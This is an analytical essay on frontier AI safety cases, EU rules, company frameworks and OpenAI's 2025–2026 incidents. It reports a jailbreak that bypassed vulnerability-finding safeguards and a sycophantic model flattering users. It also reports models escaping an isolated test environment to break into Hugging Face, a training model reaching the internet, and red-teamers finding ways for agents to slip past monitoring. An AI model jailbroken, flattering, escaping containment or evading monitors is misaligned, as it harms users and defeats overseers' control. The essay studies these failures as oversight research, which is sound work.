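In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of a widely available model. The incident tests two assumptions in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, although it was not an application of that safety case. The assumptions are that a developer can withdraw a model quickly and that people can agree on when it should.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new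 classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The episode supports the claim that a developer can act within a month. Anthropic could suspend access almost immediately, while the new classifier took longer. A developer that can't repair its safeguards in time can therefore still keep its promise by suspending access, though this cuts off all its users. The episode is weaker evidence that a developer would suspend access voluntarily, because the government forced Anthropic to do it.

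The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). No published threshold or risk estimate triggered the suspension. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak. On those facts, the uplift from this jailbreak was close to zero, and the third policy would not have required a suspension.

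That conclusion depends on the baseline, which is the world without Fable 5. If that world includes weaker models, the jailbreak adds almost nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues instead compare a model with conventional tools, which would give a larger uplift. The difference matters when several companies sell similar assistants. In the $1 billion example, suppose a rival already offers an equally capable assistant without safeguards. The risk without the developer's assistant is then $270 million, and the assistant's uplift is zero however weak its safeguards are. Every company could count its rivals' assistants in its baseline, and none would have to improve its safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by setting a common baseline that excludes comparable AI models.

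### Harms that happen faster

A one-month response cannot protect against an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks and assume that shorter ones never succeed. They leave faster harms as an open question and say that a safety case like theirs is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

Software attacks may be among these harms. In the model, safeguards work by using up the attacker's time, and continuous testing works because the developer has time to react. If a single answer contains a working attack, the developer has to prevent the first success, so it must show that the safeguards stop nearly every attempt. That requires much stronger evidence than showing that they delay attackers.

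After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale for matching the speed of response to the danger of a jailbreak. The draft scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding scores for how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that is already public gets the full score for being easy to find, so publication raises the rating even if the technique is unchanged. Staff can raise the final rating but not lower it.

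For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Acting on confirmation is a better rule for fast harms than a fixed month, but the example describes an attack already in progress, so the trigger is a lagging one. The draft also gives no deadline for confirming the severity. A developer could combine the two approaches by using forecast risk to decide how much room it needs below T, and provisionally restricting access when a report suggests that an attack could take only days, before it finishes rating the severity.

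## Revising safety cases for frontier AI: proposals, the EU code and company frameworks

The misuse safety case covers one assistant and one kind of attacker. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a wider problem because they retrain their models after release, connect them to new tools and sell them for uses that nobody listed in advance. Researchers have proposed ways to keep a safety case valid under these conditions, the European Union has included a duty to update in a code of practice, and the largest companies have published their own policies. Most of these texts describe the kinds of event that should prompt a review of the safety argument, but very few quantify them.

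### Proposals for keeping the case current

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers state before release which changes a safety case covers and which require a new one. Its sketch of a case for a widely available model allows for a year's expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and for further training using about a tenth of the original computation. The developer must write a new case once changes exceed these allowances.

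A developer can easily count computation but can only forecast how much a model will improve over a year. If users find a much better scaffold after two months, the model may gain the year's expected improvement long before the year ends. The developer therefore has to keep measuring what the model can do.

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track metrics after release that bear on particular claims in the safety case. If the case includes an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual rate in service. The developer should also update the case at regular intervals, or when an event specified in advance occurs, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak.

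The refusal rate has the same limitation as the car's camera. The developer can count a failure only if its classifier recognises the request as harmful, so the measured rate leaves out any request that attackers disguised well enough to evade the classifier.

The top claim in the sketch is far beyond measurement. It limits the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to less than one in ten million per year. Decades without such an event would be almost no evidence for that figure, so any revision has to start from indicators lower in the tree. (The discussion here does not examine *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a December 2024 paper on the same subject.)

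*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reusable argument for systems that change often. The argument's top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Four things support this claim: a controlled procedure for updates and rollbacks, a comparison with the previous version, safety performance indicators that stay within limits declared in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case.

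The comparison can miss gradual deterioration, because it requires only that the new version not be statistically significantly worse than the previous one. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety tests on each of four successive versions and finds 10, 15, 23 and 34 failures. None of the three increases is significant at the usual 5% level, so every update passes, although the failure rate has more than tripled. Comparing the fourth version with the first would reveal the change, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. A developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full review. Fixed limits on the indicators also give some protection against gradual deterioration.

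Lee and colleagues apply another of their templates to a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaces one of the two people who score each bid for a contract. On 200 synthetic bids, the human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pairs 3.0%, against a limit of 5%. If each bid counts once, 2.8% means five or six inconsistent bids, and a sample this small cannot rule out a true rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The recommendation to keep monitoring agreement is also sound because, in systems like this one, the supplier can change the model without the owner's involvement, and a change in the agreement rate may be the first sign that it has.

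### Too much evidence and too few standards

Lee and colleagues list three obstacles to doing this for frontier models. The first is the volume of evidence, because a model in constant use produces more data than anyone can review. UL 4600's definition of an indicator helps by excluding any metric that lacks a threshold or a claim. It helps less than it does for cars, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that the list of claims is very long.

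Automatic revision is the second obstacle. When a model's behaviour changes, software has to work out which parts of the argument are affected, which takes a lot of computation in a large safety case. The NASA proposal's rule for deleting branches covers only the easier half of the job, because someone still has to write the replacement. Language models can draft one, but Lee and colleagues report that the drafts are often inaccurate and lack traceable evidence unless people review them. A developer that lets a model revise its own safety case also has to assume that the model is honest, which may be one of the claims in doubt.

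The third is the lack of common standards for both tests and the systems that collect live data. Two developers may each report that attackers succeed 1% of the time, even though one tested with amateurs for an afternoon and the other with experts for a month. Similarly, when a company changes its own tests, its indicator can change even if the model hasn't.

### Starting the safety case before release

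In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli (who co-wrote the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases) and Morgan think that most research on AI safety cases starts too late. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case while they design the system and maintain it until the system leaves service. AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and for which tests before release are only part of the evidence.

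They also argue that AI researchers, who justify safety cases partly by their use in aviation and nuclear power, can't rely on that record if they adopt the name without the methods. The point is fair, but the record is more limited than it sounds. Habli himself looked for research on whether safety cases are worth their cost and found little.

Decisions made early in development matter when a developer has to revise the safety case. Suppose monitoring shows that a model gives detailed help with a dangerous chemical. If the case contains only tests of the finished model, the engineers can add a filter and test again. If it also records how they removed dangerous material from the training data, they can check whether that step missed something, and they may find that the same gap affects biology.

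Feakins and colleagues work through a similar hazard. The training data are too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse and adds further safeguards. A named risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection. Engineers record all this in a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions taken against them. When an indicator later violates its threshold, the log shows who accepted the risk and why.

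The criticism is weaker for the period after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers already propose monitoring in service, and the 2025 misuse case includes continuous testing and a deadline for correction.

### What reopens a model report in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for the code's safety and security chapter.

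Under the code, a company gives the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Together, these come close to a safety case with a list of the events that would invalidate it.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples:

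- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed or will change, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- The ways in which people use the model, or build it into other systems, have changed or will change.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments show that the original tests or the risk assessment were materially inaccurate.

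Under the fourth example, an accident with a competitor's model can require a company to update its own report. None of the five examples includes a number, but the first lets the company supply one. A developer could list as a condition that an expert red team finds a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours. The time taken would then serve as an indicator, and the company would have to update its report if it fell below 100 hours. The company can also choose conditions too vague ever to be met, though the AI Office receives the list and can object.

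Companies must also monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as rewards for people who report faults, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. Companies must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules produce evidence, but they don't require a threshold for any of it.

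The code requires measurable risk tiers, which companies define mainly by what a model can do, and a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Acting on a forecast is the right approach, for the same reason that a grace period has to begin before the risk passes its limit.

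### Deadlines and enforcement

| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to release a changed model, and the change requires an update | Reassess the risks and update the report | Before release |
| It learns that its justification may no longer hold | Update the report | "Reasonable" time |
| The model is among its most capable | Send an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
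| It approves an updated report internally | Give the AI Office access | Five business days |
| The model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Send a first incident report | Two days |
| The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Send a first incident report | Five days |
| The model contributes to a death | Send a first incident report | 10 days |
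| The model contributes to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental rights | Send a first incident report | 15 days |

The incident deadlines run from when the company learns of the model's involvement, and reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must then send further information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

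The code's short, fixed deadlines all follow harm that has already occurred. For a warning sign, such as a jailbreak that nobody has yet used, the company only has to update its report within a reasonable time. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so a slow internal review delays the deadline. If the AI Office agrees and the company sends an interim report, it can take up to 15 more business days.

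The six-month rule partly fills this gap, because an overdue revision to a leading model's report should appear at the next update. The code exempts a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools are the same as at the last report, which answers the possible objection that the rule diverts safety engineers into paperwork when nothing has changed. It also exempts a model if the company will release a more capable one in less than a month. This second exemption is less convincing, since the older model may stay in service for a long time.

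CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

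The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, its AI Office received information from companies and discussed with them how to improve their risk management. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

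### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

A company framework is a policy for all of a developer's models, while a safety case covers one system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment by the research organisation SaferAI, describes two kinds of measurement that a framework should contain. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous a model could be, usually by testing its capabilities, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

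If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Suppose a developer measures how much of a weapon-planning test novices can complete with the model's help, and how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It might require that once novices complete 50% of the test, the safeguards must be strong enough that experts need at least 200 hours to find such a jailbreak.

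The first version of the model gets novices through 40% of the test, and its safeguards hold for 120 hours, which satisfies the developer's rule. New tools then help novices get through 55%. The claim that the safeguards are adequate is now false, although they still hold for 120 hours. The claim would also become false if the capability stayed at 55% but a new jailbreak cut how long the safeguards hold from 250 hours to 120. A developer that tested only capabilities would miss the effect of the jailbreak.

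A capability score above 50% determines which claim about the safeguards has to be true, but it does not falsify any claim, so the score alone is not yet a safety performance indicator as UL 4600 uses the term. The developer also needs to justify choosing 50% and 200 hours. SaferAI wants companies to derive such pairs of thresholds from a model of the risk, include a margin for error, and commit to pausing if they cannot meet the control threshold.

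### Three companies' frameworks

The table describes the versions of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks that SaferAI assessed. Anthropic replaced its version 2.2 with a third version in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reopens an assessment | Tests that show a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" capability level | Monitoring after release, if the company considers an update necessary | Set intervals of time and computation, and regular reviews of models that need stricter safeguards |
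| Numbers | Speed of AI self-improvement | Published security levels for protecting the model from theft | The testing schedule |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Corporate governance bodies, which the framework does not identify | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and an outside trust |

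OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If such an improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now have to take four. The company would then complete about three generations in three months before it could say that the pace had been sustained. An earlier warning level, perhaps at half the 2024 time, would be more useful for deciding when to reopen a safety case.

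Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to setting a performance indicator for deployed safeguards. For models under its stricter ASL-3 standard, the company must specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and must review performance "on a reasonable cadence". The policy leaves the company to choose both the evidence and the interval. Under Google DeepMind's looser framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the company does not commit to stress-testing its safeguards periodically.

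The frameworks also differ on what happens if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level but does not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promises to pause training of more capable models and mentions withdrawal as a last resort.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic says it might require less of itself if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. A violation could therefore stop counting as one because a rival had become more reckless. An uplift baseline that includes other companies' models has the same problem.

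### How companies scored on monitoring

SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher made the first assessment of most criteria, another covered governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%.

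The companies did better at monitoring capabilities than safeguards. Anthropic had the highest score for monitoring key risk indicators, 64%, and received full marks for scheduling tests by both time and computation. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score for monitoring key control indicators, 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. A developer that follows such a framework may learn promptly that its model has become more capable, but not that its safeguards have stopped working.

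Thresholds were even rarer. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers, which can raise the risk even if the developer changes nothing. Nine had almost no process for finding new kinds of risk after release.

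These scores rate the companies' documents and don't measure what the companies do. A company with good monitoring would score badly if its framework were short, and a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The method also gives credit for any commitment, whatever its quality, so a company could score points for a threshold too high to detect any danger. Google DeepMind earned 50% on one monitoring criterion for saying that it may update its safety cases, which seems generous.

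The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, one point more than Google DeepMind, while another assessment that covered more than the frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The individual scores are therefore less reliable than the pattern across all 12 companies, because an assessor would have to make a large error to miss numerical limits on safeguards in a dozen public documents.

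### Judgement or fixed thresholds

SaferAI deliberately marks down phrases such as "we may consider", so its scores are not evidence on whether companies should commit to fixed thresholds. Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to rely more on judgement. Nobody understands future models well enough to know which measures will make them safe, and a detailed rule may lock in a poor one. Regulators are slow to change rules and know less about the models than the developers do. A safety case lets the developer use whatever evidence suits the model, as long as the developer can show that the model is safe enough.

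A fixed threshold for refusal rates can mislead. Suppose a company promises its model will refuse at least 99% of the requests its classifier flags as harmful. It then gives vetted toxicologists access, and the model rightly answers many of their questions about poisons. The rate falls to 97%, although the danger has not increased. A later version refuses 99.5%, but the few requests it answers include the most dangerous ones. The threshold gives the wrong result both times, whereas an expert who read the answers would judge both cases correctly.

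Discretion creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that exercise it also have a product to sell. Buhl and colleagues concede that outsiders find safety cases harder to scrutinise than rules, and that enforcement becomes less consistent. SaferAI found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of cyberattack skills. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August 2025. It may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

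The law can also discourage companies from making precise commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. A violation is easier to prove if the company promised to act when jailbreaks succeed more than 1% of the time than if it promised only "appropriate" action. Unless regulators also require measurable commitments, companies that make them take on more legal risk than companies that stay vague.

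Much of this disagreement disappears if a fixed threshold decides only when a review must begin. In American reactor oversight, for example, too many unplanned shutdowns trigger an inspection, but no number of them forces the regulator to close a plant. If AI reviews worked the same way, a false alarm would take some staff time, and experts could still conclude that the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards because each argument has to fit its system. That is a good reason not to dictate what an argument must contain, but it doesn't apply to a rule about when to re-examine one.

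Buhl and colleagues also accept fixed rules for risks that experts understand well. As the most advanced models become more capable, regulators could turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into rules for models as capable as the ones those cases covered.

A developer can meet the EU code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The developer could promise that this executive will open such a review within a day if experts find a universal jailbreak in under 200 hours. The executive would then have three more days to restrict the model or give the AI Office a written reason for leaving it in service.

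## Rollback and training pauses at OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 and paused part of its training twice in 2026. Its public accounts do not show that a measurement crossing a set limit forced any of these decisions. A predefined capability level contributed to the pause announced in August 2026, and a broken security boundary led to the one in September.

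### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explained what went wrong a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the version because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

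User ratings were a poor check on this fault because people tend to like flattery, which can raise a sycophantic model's score. In this update, OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The training and the user trial therefore shared a bias toward flattery.

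OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this reduced the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days. The rollback was easy to justify because the earlier version had been in service until the week before.

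OpenAI had no indicator for sycophancy, so no threshold breach triggered the rollback. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

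Letting testers' impressions block a release is sensible, but a company under pressure to ship can still explain an impression away. It could set a threshold for impressions too. Suppose ten testers try each update separately, and each has a 5% chance of feeling that a perfectly good model is off. If three such reports block the release, a good update is blocked about 1% of the time. If a sycophantic model feels off to 40% of testers, the rule catches it 83% of the time. (These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.)

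### The August 2026 pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test their full abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. It disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), along with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models intended for release.

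Right after the July incident, OpenAI also halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met new security requirements. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI did not give a numerical threshold for letting that run proceed.

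A threshold set in advance partly explains this, since OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. That framework is still the basis of the company's approach, including the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to address California and EU rules. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

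The dates suggest that the finding about Astra was not the only trigger for the pause. If the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it, it began by 4 August, at least three days before the finding. The company names both Astra and the July incident as reasons for slowing down, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The two reasons are stronger together. They resemble the paired risk and control indicators that SaferAI recommends, except that here people judged both the risk and the control without numerical measures. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If isolation failed to contain that model, there was little reason to expect it to contain Astra.

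Under the framework, the company's leadership makes that judgement, advised by a safety group. OpenAI was right to act when Astra only "may" have reached the Critical level, because that threshold concerns severe harm.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company was already rewriting the framework. It had good reason to, since most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But changing a threshold just after a model may have crossed it carries the same risk as raising the limit on missed objects for the lifts. OpenAI should show what both the old rule and the new one would require of Astra.

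Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but the absence of a pause is no evidence for it, because a company whose monitoring misses an incident will not pause either.

### Half an hour to alert and half an hour to decide

OpenAI's classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The August announcement also introduced deadlines for staff. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity.

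If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In Austin, by contrast, Waymo's cars kept driving while the company and the school district disagreed about the risk.

The first 30 minutes begin when monitoring detects something, which may be long after the model started to misbehave. Detection therefore needs its own time limit, as with Clymer and colleagues' grace period. The company could test whether monitoring meets that limit by staging harmless breaches and timing how long the monitor takes to detect them.

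OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers (the computation a model uses to produce output), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If that inference makes up half the cost of a training run, monitoring makes the run about 10% more expensive. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to monitor less, so a separate indicator should track the share of activity under monitoring.

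### The September 2026 pause

On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that its environment was supposed to block. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. This timeline comes from OpenAI's report, as covered by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

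| Step | August target | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of monitoring picking up the activity | Within 15 minutes of the behaviour |
| Start of human review | No separate target | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Pause, unless the alert is shown to be false | Within 30 minutes | About 2.5 hours after the review began |

Detection was fast, but the response took about two hours longer than the August rule allows for a serious breach. The rule may not have applied, because it covers only alerts of the highest priority, and the timeline does not give this alert's priority. If it did not apply, the alert's classification needs attention, because the new isolation was meant to prevent unauthorised internet access.

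OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The August rule tells staff to pause the flagged activity, so the 11-day halt to other runs went well beyond it and was probably a judgement call. The halt was reasonable because a single event disproves the claim that models in training cannot reach the internet. Other runs relied on the same claim, and nobody could know whether they were safe until engineers had found the cause.

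During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, so that security would no longer depend on a single layer. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on 23 October, also describes moving training into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries. These attacks provide better evidence that the boundaries hold than a week without incidents would, because they test the boundaries directly. At the start of the next pause, OpenAI could announce a condition for resuming training, such as a set number of hours of attacks on the repaired environment without an escape.

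### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works at the infrastructure level, so researchers do not need to write a stop function into their own programs. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research workloads stop producing output.

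An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 900 actions in 2.5 hours and three or four in 35 seconds. The number of agents also matters, as the number of lifts in a fleet does. OpenAI mentions a research project in which 10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem. At the same pace, they would take about 35,000 actions in the 35 seconds before a halt took effect.

However, Control Room speeds up only the last step. On 20 September most of the time passed between the start of the review and the stop, and the public timeline does not show how staff divided that time between making the decision and carrying it out. OpenAI's other change may therefore matter more. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, software now stops the job automatically and pages the security team. Of all OpenAI's published rules, this comes closest to an indicator with a fixed consequence,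 because the threshold is a single event and the run stops without anyone's approval.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published initial guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company believes structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

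Applying safety cases to training partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI researchers start them too late. It also creates a difficulty that aircraft engines don't pose, because a model changes throughout a run and tests from the first week don't describe the model that exists in the sixth. A safety case for training has to specify how much the model may improve before staff test it again.

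Including incident investigations allows an incident to weaken the case for continuing. The September incident shows how this could work. The internet access disproved the claim about isolation, the investigation found the cause, and the new blocks gave engineers grounds to restore the claim. OpenAI now investigates any safeguard failure, even if it causes no harm, so these investigations can provide both leading and lagging indicators.

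The people who write the safety case also have to learn about incidents. Any employee can report one, and OpenAI says it will disclose an incident publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed under this procedure dated back as far as the previous October. Six business days is a clear improvement on eleven months, although someone must first notice and report the incident.

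OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. This is a real concern because a new model may be able to get around safeguards that worked on its predecessor. By contrast, an aircraft engine's service record is useful evidence because the next engine of that type will behave much like the last.

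OpenAI could make some claims about training without fully understanding a model's behaviour. For example, it could claim today that staff stop any run within an hour of a serious breach, measure every response and publish the results. Unlike an aspiration, a claim like this can be violated. The September response would have violated it, and OpenAI would have had to explain the delay and correct it before continuing. OpenAI is working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules, and this claim would be a good place to start.

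### Gaps in the monitoring

All of these measures depend on effective monitoring of what the models do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment. One researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research ran the test from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to internal code and the monitor's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was then making.

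The researchers estimated that 99.2% of the activity of OpenAI's internal Codex agents, which write software, was eligible for monitoring, compared with only 75% to 94% of other agent traffic from the company's strongest models. From May to July, a gap that OpenAI staff had already noticed left about 10% of eligible Codex activity unmonitored, so the monitor probably covered about 89% of all internal Codex activity. Staff fixed the gap during the review.

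The researchers also found ways for an agent to avoid the monitor, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers could not check whether any agent had used the gap that staff already knew about. However, the monitor saw nearly everything that an agent saw, its instructions covered sabotage and deception, and it failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests.

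A monitor that covers 89% of activity will miss about one incident in nine if incidents are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored activity. That is a fair assumption about pedestrians, who do not choose to walk where a car's camera fails, but an agent trying to avoid detection may choose to act where it is not monitored. The unmonitored 11% could then contain most of the serious incidents, and a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

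The review also found that reinforcement learning runs were not covered when the review began. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning. A separate system may have monitored the training runs, or the two accounts may define coverage differently. In either case, an outsider who read only OpenAI's statement would have thought the coverage was better than METR and Redwood found.

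OpenAI responded that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) notes that METR has not evaluated this claim. By November the company said it monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. The September alert shows that training monitoring caught at least one real incident quickly, but not how many others it missed.

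### What outsiders cannot check

In April 2025, anyone with a ChatGPT account could see that GPT-4o had become overly flattering. But the public cannot observe training runs, so what it knows about the 2026 incidents depends on OpenAI and the few outsiders the company gives access. The public cannot confirm that the patches work, that monitoring now covers what OpenAI says it covers, or that a halt takes 35 seconds in practice. Nor can it tell whether the runs that resumed on 1 October had the documentation OpenAI had called for three days earlier.

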